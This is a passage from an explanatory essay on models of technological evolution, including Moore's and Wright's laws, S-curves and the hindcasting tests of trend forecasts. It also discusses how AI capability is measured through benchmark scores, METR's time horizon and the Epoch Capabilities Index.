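# Models of Technological Evolution and Whether They Can Predict the Growth of AI Capabilities

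## What is technological evolution, and what must a model of it explain?

Technological evolution is the change in tools, machines and methods as people alter existing designs, keep the versions that work better and build on them. Sociologists, economists and engineers have studied it for about a century, and several have proposed general models meant to apply to technologies as different as aircraft, computer chips and solar panels. The best-known model is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The rapid progress of artificial intelligence (AI) has given such models a new use. If many unrelated technologies have improved according to the same few rules, those rules might also help forecast what AI systems will be able to do years from now.

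In this literature, a technology is any reproducible means to an end, such as a battery, a way of making steel, or a computer program. A performance measure is a number that tracks how good or cheap the technology is, such as dollars per watt or tasks solved. Most technologies have several measures, and one can improve while another gets worse, as when a car engine gains power but loses fuel economy. The frontier is the best performance anyone has reached on a given measure.

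Locating the technological frontier takes judgement. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronics distributors. For each attribute, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they took the 99th percentile of each year's listings (the 1st percentile where lower is better) and defined the frontier as the best such value up to that year. Using a percentile rather than the single best product reduces the influence of outliers, and using the best value to date means the frontier never gets worse. Across the 29 attributes they examined most closely, the median share of listings that reached at least three quarters of the frontier value was 1.46 per cent, so the frontier shows little about what most buyers own.

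### Three shapes of growth

Most proposed laws of improvement use one of three curves. One is exponential change, in which a quantity changes by the same percentage in each equal span of time. For example, if a solar panel costs $100 today and its price falls by 20 per cent every year, it will cost $80 after one year, $64 after two and about $51 after three. According to the generalised form of Moore's law, technologies improve exponentially, each at its own rate.

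Wright's law, which economists also call the experience curve, is a power law that relates price to cumulative production instead of time. Suppose a panel costs $100 when the industry has made 1,000 of them, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 20 per cent. The price is then $80 at 2,000 panels, $64 at 4,000 and $51 at 8,000. The formula is cost = a·x^(−w), where x is the number of units made so far. The fraction of the cost that remains after a doubling is the progress ratio, 2^(−w), so a ratio of 0.8 means a w of about 0.32.

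A factory that makes a steady 1,000 panels a year gets its first price cut after one year, its second two years later and its third four years after that. But if cumulative production doubles every year, the prices match those of the exponential example exactly. This is the usual explanation for why the two rules often give similar forecasts, a pattern that Lafond and colleagues (2017) set out to clarify in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*

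Growth towards a ceiling follows an S-curve. The most common form is the logistic, y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the pace and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth is fastest. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with a logistic curve that starts from the same value at almost the same pace but has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Doubling every year | Logistic, ceiling of 100 |
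|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

After three years the two differ by about 6 per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten they differ more than elevenfold. Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and AI, argue in their entry on technological forecasting that every real exponential has stopped sooner or later, so anyone who extends one should ask what might stop it. Assuming an S-curve is also risky. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), which divides the curve into phases of introduction, growth and maturity, warns that forecasts become much less accurate when a technology does not follow the assumed shape.

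Charts of such growth usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as high as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A power law becomes straight only when the horizontal axis is logarithmic too. On an ordinary axis, fifty years of progress in computer chips would look like a flat line followed by a nearly vertical one. But a logarithmic axis makes large errors look small. A point that misses the line by a third of the distance between 10 and 100 is wrong by more than a factor of two.

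### The comparison with biology

Some of the people who built these models meant "evolution" almost literally. Biological evolution needs variation among organisms, selection of those that leave more offspring, and retention of their traits through heredity. The American sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan thought that inventions develop in much the same way. *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) quotes the first principle of Gilfillan's 1935 book: "An invention is an evolution, rather than a series of creations". His main example was the ship. Americans credited Robert Fulton with the steamboat, but Gilfillan replied that nobody had ever invented the steamship, because people had been developing it bit by bit for centuries and had not finished.

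Gilfillan's colleague William Ogburn had evidence for the same view. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) recounts that in 1922 Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that different people had made independently, such as the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both found. If several people arrive at the same thing at about the same time, it must depend a good deal on existing knowledge. Ogburn rejected biological explanations of social change because biological change is far too slow to account for it, but by 1950 he had described a sequence for culture that paralleled biological evolution. New elements appear through invention, which he compared to mutation. They accumulate because people keep what is useful and replace the less efficient with the more efficient. Then they spread to other places, and the rest of society adjusts.

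Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, carried the idea into economics. In their account, a firm mostly follows routines, its settled ways of making, pricing and researching things, rather than working out its best possible plan as textbook theory supposes. It looks for better routines when results disappoint. Routines play the part of genes because they persist from year to year, they differ between firms, and the market selects among them. A firm with profitable routines grows, so those routines spread to a larger share of the industry. Geoffrey Hodgson, an economist who has built on the book, describes this as Darwinian selection at a level above individuals and genes.

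The parallel with biological evolution fails in at least two ways. Genetic mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, whereas designers look ahead. Moore's law shows an effect of this foresight that has no counterpart in biology. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law's origins, the prediction became self-fulfilling because the semiconductor industry took it as a target and pressed its engineers for the breakthroughs that would keep it true.

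Separate lines of technology can also merge. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) described rival ways of shrinking electronics, one based on thin films and another on semiconductors. Supporters of semiconductor circuits were already adding film resistors to their chips, while supporters of thin films were learning to attach semiconductor devices to their films. Biological lineages share traits less freely. Bacteria swap genes, but no mammal has acquired wings from a bird. Borrowing between technologies is central to the economist W. Brian Arthur's *The Nature of Technology* (2009), in which new technologies arise as combinations of existing ones.

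### Describing, explaining and forecasting

A model of technological evolution can describe how performance has changed, explain why it changed, or forecast how it will change. A model that does one of these well may not do the others well, and much of the disagreement over particular models comes from treating success at one as proof of success at another.

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, conjectured that the cost of making a given model of aeroplane in a given plant falls as a power function of the number produced so far (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*). Others later extended this to whole industries, and often assumed that producing more causes costs to fall. If it does, a government has good reason to subsidise a young industry, since extra production will push costs down until the product can compete. But the curve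 would fit the past just as well if costs fell for some other reason and the cheaper goods then sold better, in which case the subsidy would achieve little.

Gilfillan turned to forecasting in 1937, in an essay called "The Prediction of Inventions" and in his contribution to a United States government report, *Technological Trends and National Policy*. His evolutionary view led him to expect a high rate of success. Large inventions consist of many small ones, which form trends that a forecaster can extend. Several different devices can also serve the same purpose, so a forecaster can foresee that a purpose will be met without knowing which device will meet it. Mahmud Farooque, in a 2026 editorial for a journal of technology assessment, calls the report a decisive turning point from speculative fiction to systematic analysis. Military planners took up forecasting after the Second World War.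 *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) dates modern technology forecasting from a 1945 study for the US Army Air Forces, after which the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method for combining expert judgements.

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, attempted all three jobs in a few pages. His description rested on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, which showed the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubling every year. His explanation was that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, until defects become so common that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected better manufacturing to raise that number to about 1,000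 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and to 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum, the industry met the projection, and in 1975 Moore lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. His explanation shows why denser chips were economical, but not why the doubling should take one year rather than three.

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) mainly sought to explain technological change. Economists of the time tended to attribute innovation either to demand or to advances in science. Dosi found both accounts too simple because the first treats firms as choosing from a menu of ready options and the second leaves out economic conditions. He defined a technological paradigm as a shared model of what a technology is, together with the problems that engineers think are worth solving. For the microprocessor, those problems include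 increasing computing capacity and shrinking dimensions. A trajectory is the path of improvement that results from working on them. Extrapolating a trend therefore seems more reliable within a paradigm than across a change of paradigm, and the trend itself can't be used to predict when such a change will come.

The list of things to explain has grown since. In a later survey, *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, Dosi and Nelson ask, among other things, whether innovation follows any invariant process, how much of it is due to chance and how much to necessity, and how far early events determine its later path. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) judged the issues behind the 1982 book to be very much alive.

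Forecasters have returned to Wright's and Moore's laws with better statistics. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of such work at Oxford, including the model that Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, fitted to 53 technologies. These models estimate a range of likely outcomes but explain very little about causes, which forecasting may not require. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether market information improves forecasts of advances at the frontier. For 204 attributes of electronic components, they added twenty indicators, including measures of product mix and competition between manufacturers, to a model that used only the frontier's own history. The forecasts did not improve. This result doesn't rule out a role for markets in progress, because catalogue data contain neither prices nor quantities sold and may be a poor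 measure of demand.

### Measuring what an AI system can do

Moore could count the transistors on a chip, and two engineers with the same chip and a good microscope will agree on the number. Researchers can't count an AI system's ability this way, so they have to infer it from test results.

The simplest estimate of an AI system's capability is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that the system gets right. A system that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly has a sampling error of about four percentage points, because another hundred questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. The score also depends on the wording of the instructions and on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools or try again. Each benchmark covers only a limited band of difficulty. Weak systems all score near the floor, which is 25 per cent on a four-option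 test because they can guess, and strong systems all score near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores on most benchmarks bunch at the top within years or even months of release.

The time horizon measures AI capability as a length of time instead of a percentage. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. METR's researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that take from a few seconds to many hours. They then run an AI system on the same tasks and fit a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

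A system with a one-hour horizon and a typical slope might succeed on 80 per cent of twelve-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks take humans, and the system itself may need only minutes for a one-hour task. The human timings and the choice of tasks both make the horizon estimate uncertain, and estimates of the longest horizons become unreliable if the test contains few tasks long enough for the system to fail.

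The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method, assume that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 should score about 82 per cent, and one with a capability of 4 practically 100. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The 2025 fit estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

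Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, because stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves every predicted score unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense reading, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 stood at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Only the difference between these values is meaningful, not their ratio, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The published ECI uses a different scaling. The error bars show how far one model's value can move before the overall fit worsens by 5 per cent, so they are not ordinary confidence intervals.

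A single number for overall ability also leaves out differences between skills. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

The time horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. When Ho and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the time horizon to their capability scores, the scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. On their fitted line, one extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Steady growth on the capability scale is therefore exponential growth in time horizon, so whether AI progress looks like a straight line or an exponential curve depends partly on which measure a chart shows. The S-shaped formula inside the index does not imply that AI progress will level off, because it describes how scores on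 a single test respond to capability, and the fit does not use dates.

### Capability, use and effects

All of these measures concern what a technology can do, which is separate from how many people use it and how it affects them. An AI system could pass every medical examination and still change nothing in hospitals that do not use it. The literature has not always separated capability, adoption and impact. *Beyond S-curves*, for instance, counts adoption rates and even the number of news articles about a technology as indicators of its performance.

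The gap between capability and use has often been long. Godin reports that Gilfillan estimated in 1935 that an important invention took on average 24 years to go from the first working machine or patent to practical use, 14 more to reach commercial success and another 12 to reach important use. Capability and use can also advance at different paces. The economist Joseph Schumpeter held that economies change in jumps, but he told Gilfillan in a 1935 letter that he saw no conflict with a gradual view of invention. In the passage that Ballandonne reproduces, Schumpeter compares innovation to lightning, which releases all at once a charge that has built up continuously.

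Social effects come later still. Ogburn described a typical chain in which a new technology first changes industry, then institutions such as government and the family, and finally people's beliefs. He thought the delay was useful because it gives a society time to study an invention before most people have it. But he found the effects hard to predict, since one tendency can cancel another and inventions have consequences nobody anticipated.

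## How well do past trends in cost and performance predict later ones?

The standard way to test a trend forecast is hindcasting. A forecaster uses only the prices up to 1975, say, to forecast later prices, then compares the forecasts with the actual prices. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to past data, because a curve with enough adjustable parameters will fit almost anything. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies. They also calculated how large the errors should be if their model was right, so they could judge whether a given error was surprising.

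### Moore's law as a random walk

Forecasters usually apply the generalised Moore's law by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost. This treats every deviation as temporary. If a shortage of silicon pushes the price of solar panels above the line this year, the forecast for next year is still a point on the line. Farmer and Lafond assumed instead that shocks last. Their model is a random walk with drift:

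log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, and n is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. A drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by slightly less than 10 per cent in a typical year. A K of 0.15 means that the change in any one year commonly differs from that by about 15 percentage points. Because shocks are permanent, the forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from the trend line.

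To forecast t years ahead, they averaged the last m yearly changes in log cost, multiplied by t and added the result to the latest log cost. The average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, since the costs in between cancel out.

### Why the error grows with distance

Even a forecaster who knew the true drift exactly could not predict the new shock that arrives each year. The shocks are independent and each has variance K², so after t years they contribute tK² to the variance of the forecast error.

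In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from m noisy yearly changes. An average of m independent changes has a variance of K²/m around the true value. The forecast multiplies this average by t, which multiplies its variance by t², so the mistake about the drift contributes t²K²/m. This mistake comes from past shocks, which are independent of future ones, and the two variances therefore add:

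variance of the forecast error = K²(t + t²/m)

The table gives the factor by which a forecast would be off at one standard deviation, for a technology with a K of 0.1.

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

One year ahead, nearly all the error comes from the next shock, so a longer record hardly helps. Future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally when the forecast horizon, t, equals the length of the record, m. At longer horizons, error in the estimated drift contributes more.

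K is also an estimate, and five yearly changes are too few to estimate it well. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by using Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. When they measured errors in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error was (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what it would be if K were known exactly, where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate K. That factor is 2 for five changes and close to 1 for thirty.

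The derivation assumes that one year's shock has no bearing on the next. Real cost data often violate this, partly because a yearly figure is an average over twelve months, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes resemble each other. When shocks tend to repeat, they cancel out less and forecasts miss by more. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year. Their corrected variance is K²A*/(1 + θ²), where

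A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(t + t²/m)

When θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. For long records and distant forecasts, the correction approximately multiplies the simpler formula's variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), a simplification that Lafond and colleagues gave in their later study of experience curves. At θ = 0.63, the value Farmer and Lafond chose, this factor is about 1.9.

### What the hindcasts showed

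Most of the cost records came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Costs fell by about 39 per cent a year for transistors, 57 per cent for sequencing a human-sized genome, and 2 per cent for milk. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Five changes is a very small sample, but many records covered only 15 or 20 years, and a short window left more years to test the forecasts against.

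Farmer and Lafond pooled 6,391 forecasts by dividing each error by the technology's own K. The squared errors grew roughly in proportion to t + t²/m, but they were about twice as large as the version with independent shocks predicts. Allowing successive shocks to be correlated, with a θ of 0.63, removed the difference at almost every forecast distance. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further out, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, but few records were long enough to test this.

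The value of θ is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and with that value the predicted distribution of errors failed their statistical test. Perhaps θ compensates for something the model omits, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond also think that using a single θ for every technology is probably wrong. Their error bars are best understood as based partly on theory and partly on calibration to past errors.

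Longer windows of past data gave better forecasts, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in most detail. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly steady, because older data would make forecasts worse if the rates kept shifting. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier progress. On the fitted line, the noise K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a technology whose log cost falls by 0.5 a year would have a K of about 0.4.

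### Solar panels, coal and nuclear power

Farmer and Lafond illustrated such a forecast with solar modules, meaning the panels without installation. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15.

The year 2030 is 17 years ahead of 2013, so the expected change in log cost is −1.7. This gives a median price of $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about 15 cents. The uncertainty takes a few more steps:

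- With independent shocks, t + t²/m is 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8.
- With a θ of 0.63, the corrected figure A*/(1 + θ²) is about 47.4.
- The square root of 47.4 is 6.9, and multiplying by K gives a standard deviation of 1.03 in log cost.

The range within two standard deviations of the median forecast runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. Modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 only if log cost finished more than 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, above the median forecast. The probability of that is about 5 per cent. It would be only about 1 per cent if shocks were independent, so the choice of θ considerably changes the estimated probability of unlikely outcomes.

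The same model gives very different forecasts for coal and nuclear power than for solar power. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years and, adjusted for inflation, was about the same in the 2010s as in 1890. A random walk without drift describes it adequately, so the best forecast is the current price. Nuclear power became commercial in 1956, at about the same time as solar cells, but the cost of its electricity then doubled or tripled. The model doesn't explain why nuclear costs rose while solar costs fell, because it estimates each technology's drift from its past costs.

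The flat price of coal also limits how cheap coal-fired electricity can get. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), which Farmer and Lafond drew on, broke that electricity's cost into its parts. Plants became cheaper to build until about 1980, then more expensive. Fuel makes up roughly 40 per cent of the total cost, and a typical plant turns a third of the heat into electricity. Doubling that efficiency would only halve the fuel needed, while the cost of solar modules was halving about every seven and a half years. Farmer and Lafond also considered a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and whose cost stayed constant. On the median forecast, modules would become cheaper than this competitor in 2024.

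Later prices allow a rough check of the forecast for 2025, which had a median of 25 cents and a range whose lower end was about 5 cents. The average price of a module fell by 75 per cent after 2017, according to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*. That fall would have brought the price to about 21 cents even if modules had still cost $0.82 in 2017. Prices had already dropped well before then, so modules became clearly cheaper than the median forecast but stayed within the predicted range.

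A more precise check is difficult because price series differ. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources and relies on European prices from 2010 onward. Prices can also diverge from costs. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that module prices fell dramatically between 2022 and 2025, and that they then held steady into early 2026 while the Chinese industry planned to cut production. Some of the fall may reflect oversupply rather than cheaper manufacturing.

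The cost of solar electricity has fallen more slowly than forecast, unlike the cost of the panels. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) forecast that electricity from household systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error range for 2030 of 0.4 to 11 cents. They put the cost for large plants at about two thirds of this. Interpolating between the two dates gives a little over 2 cents for large plants in 2025. PV Tech reports an actual global average of 4.4 cents for that year, slightly more than the year before. Inflation accounts for part of the gap, and the result is well inside the error range, but progress was slower than the central forecast. Wiring, mounting and installation have not become cheaper as quickly as modules, as Farmer and Lafond had warned. The choice of performance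 measure therefore determined whether a forecaster would have been too cautious, as with modules, or too optimistic, as with electricity.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

In their 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues mainly set out to compare six laws on 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, and a law due to Goddard in which cost depends on annual production, so that costs fall only through economies of scale. The other two laws combined variables: one from the economist William Nordhaus used time and cumulative production, and one from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen used cumulative and annual production.

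The combined laws fared badly. Nordhaus's fitted the past well but produced such large and erratic forecast errors that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the ranking. Sinclair's was among the weaker laws for forecasts far ahead, probably because its extra parameter also fitted noise. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. Goddard's was worse for forecasts a short time ahead, which suggests that past production holds some information that the current scale of production does not. The differences among the ranked laws were small. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecaster gains much more from knowing how erratic a technology is than from choosing the right law.

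Lafond and colleagues compared the two most accurate laws, Wright's and Moore's, again, using random-walk versions of both and data on 51 technologies. For Wright's law, they used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law. When the cost forecast from one law was too low, the forecast from the other was usually too low by a similar amount.

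Moore's law and Wright's law coincide when production grows exponentially at a steady rate, as Devendra Sahal showed in 1979. Suppose that cost falls as e^(−at) while cumulative production x grows as e^(gt). Then t equals ln(x)/g, so cost falls as x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law with an exponent w of a/g. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues estimated a w of 0.380 and a yearly growth in log cumulative production of 0.318. The product of the two, 0.121, matches the yearly fall in log cost that they measured directly.

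Ups and downs in yearly production do little to help tell the laws apart, because cumulative production smooths them out. A bad year for a brewery has little effect on the total amount of beer it has made since it opened. Lafond and colleagues showed that the variance of growth in cumulative production is roughly the variance of growth in yearly production times tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent and g is the average growth rate of production. If production grows by about 10 per cent a year, only about a twentieth of the variance remains. Cumulative production then grows at a nearly steady rate, so a law based on it gives much the same forecasts as a law based on time.

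The two laws would give different forecasts if the growth rate of production changed. If the growth of cumulative solar production dropped by half, the fall in log cost would slow from about 0.12 a year to 0.06 under Wright's law but continue unchanged under Moore's law. The database contains too few such cases to decide between them. Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law for business-as-usual forecasts because it is simpler and needs no separate forecast of production. Neither set of hindcasts can establish whether production causes costs to fall.

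### Trends that speed up

The rate of improvement may look constant in percentage terms only because the data cover short periods. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examined six measures of computing: the storage, transmission and processing of information, each with and without regard to cost. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century, so they ran from punched cards and mechanical calculators to optical disks and integrated circuits. The study included only record-setting performances.

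Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves, y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), in which t is the calendar date and λ sets the shape. The curve is an exponential when λ is zero and grows faster than that when λ is negative, with a doubling time that shrinks over time. The fitted λ was significantly below zero in all six series, so they rejected the plain exponential for each one.

Curves with a negative λ reach infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, performance is proportional to 1/(100 − t), with t in years. It doubles after 50 years, again after another 25 and again after another 12.5, and becomes infinite at year 100. No physical device can perform infinitely well, so if such a curve describes the past correctly, the trend has to break before that date. The estimated dates of infinite performance were too uncertain to be useful.

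Other curves fitted about as well. One consisted of two ordinary exponentials with different growth rates, much like the break around the Second World War that Nordhaus had found in computing speed. Another was a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. The curves nearly coincide within the data but differ widely a few decades beyond it. Nagy and colleagues could reject a constant rate but could not say what should replace it, and they warned that a good fit to the past may not predict anything.

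Despite this complication, Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less. Their main tests looked at most 20 years ahead. Including forecasts of up to 73 years made little difference, but only the record for milk was long enough to test forecasts more than about 35 years ahead. Other researchers have the opposite worry, that trends will level off. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that apparent S-curves are usually short stretches of a noisy exponential. It cites the optical process for printing patterns on chips, whose performance seemed to flatten but then kept improving.

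### Models and experts

Most organisations that want a forecast ask experts. Farmer and Lafond point out that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) add in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that many expert forecasts are seriously overconfident, with actual values too often falling outside the stated range.

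Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from structured interviews with experts and from four statistical methods, each based on Moore's or Wright's law. The statistical methods' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Their median forecasts were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by CMCC, one of the institutes involved in the study.

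Meng and colleagues tested only six technologies over at most ten years, and they declined to conclude that models generally beat experts. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both models and experts were higher than the actual cost. The researchers think this was probably because policy and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six results are not independent and provide much less evidence than six separate tests would.

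Experts remain useful where a technology is too new to have a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much its design must change from site to site, rather than estimating future costs. The researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. In tests on wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

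### How far the evidence can be trusted

The database is a biased sample of technologies. Its compilers took what they could find, much of it from papers about experience curves, and researchers seldom write such papers about products that failed. Chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group make up a large part of the database. Lafond and colleagues admit that the bias is probably strong. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis on randomly chosen halves of their data and found the same growth in errors. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few technologies, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the bias, because each random half has the same bias as the full sample.

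Farmer and Lafond added to this problem by dropping 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, because they wanted to study improving technologies. That is a reasonable subject, but they chose the technologies using the full record, including years that the hindcasts then treated as unknown. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies were about to stall and removed them. The tests therefore give a fair idea of how well a trend continues when a technology keeps improving, but they probably overstate how often that happens.

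Another common objection is that trends break. Farmer and Lafond agree, and say their data contain several clear examples. They reply that their hindcasts covered those breaks, so the measured errors already include the effects. Solar modules, for instance, departed from their trend in the early 2000s, which is one reason the range for 2030 is so wide. The reply is convincing for breaks of the size and frequency seen in the 53 technologies. It is less convincing for a change that affects many technologies together, as seems to have happened in energy, or for one with no precedent in the data.

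The formula omits a further source of uncertainty for young technologies, because forecasters must decide what to count as experience. *The structure of technological learning* compared several defensible assumptions about how experience with electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, is shared between regions, designs and components. These assumptions led to materially different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate.

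These studies mostly forecast the cost of a fixed unit, which is their most serious limit for anyone interested in new abilities. Farmer and Lafond chose unit cost because the data exist and allow comparison between technologies. They concede that the unit itself often changes, since a television set from 1990 is hardly the same product as one from 1970. They think this makes their results conservative, because more consistent units would remove noise and improve the forecasts.

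Some tests use performance instead of cost. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes one in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for the next four years fell within the predicted range. The 2011 study of computing also used performance. But in each case the researchers knew beforehand which quantity to track, and its meaning did not change. Even a correct forecast in 1970 of the number of transistors on a chip in 2014 would have contained no information about web search or video calls.

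## Why do improvement curves take the shapes they do?

Hindcasts can show that costs tend to follow an exponential or a power law, but not why. The most developed explanation is that engineers improve a technology by trial and error, and improvements become harder to find as the technology gets better. Simple equations based on this idea produce a power law like Wright's.

### One part, improved by chance

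*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) models manufacturing progress as a random search through a fixed population of possible methods. Muth thought that earlier theories either did not fit the main facts or assumed what they were supposed to explain.

In a simple model, a technology has a single part. Engineers keep trying new methods, each equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1, and adopt one only if it is cheaper than the current method. The chance that an attempt succeeds therefore equals the current cost and falls with it, from one in two at a cost of 0.5 to one in ten at 0.1 and one in a hundred at 0.01.

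When an attempt succeeds, the new cost is equally likely to be anywhere below the old one, so on average it is half the old one. The expected fall per attempt is therefore the chance of success, c, times the average saving, c/2:

dc/dt = −c²/2

If the initial cost is 1 and t is the number of attempts, the solution is c = 2/(t + 2). When t is large, this is close to 2/t, so cost is roughly proportional to 1/t and ten times as many attempts reduce it to about a tenth.

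This shortcut gets the shape right but the level wrong by a factor of about two, because it treats every run as having average luck. The current cost is the lowest of t random draws, and the average of that minimum is exactly 1/(t + 1), or 0.1 after nine attempts and 0.01 after 99. Each success cuts the cost by about the same percentage as the one before, which would give an exponential if successes came at a steady rate. But each success also takes about twice as many attempts to find as the one before, so the curve is a power law instead.

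Muth's theory also fits some facts that a plain power law leaves out. Progress starts more slowly than the later trend would suggest, and improvements come irregularly. Costs also eventually stop falling, because a fixed population of methods has a lowest-cost member.

If cost is proportional to 1/t, it halves each time t doubles. This is a progress ratio of 50 per cent, which means much faster progress than the typical 80 per cent. The model predicts slower progress if cheaper methods are rarer. Suppose the chance that a random method costs less than c is c^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how hard the part is to improve. The case above has a γ of 1. With a γ of 3, halving the cost makes the next improvement eight times rarer, and cost falls as t^(−1/3). Most technologies also have many parts, which may slow progress further by interfering with one another.

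### Parts that disturb one another

Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues (1998), in *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation*, extended the search to designs with many parts. They described production as a recipe, a complete description of the engineering process, in which changing one step can alter the cost of others. For suitably chosen parameters, their simulations of learning on a factory floor produced curves that matched observed experience curves. However, a simulation does not explain why the curves match or which feature of a design determines the rate of improvement.

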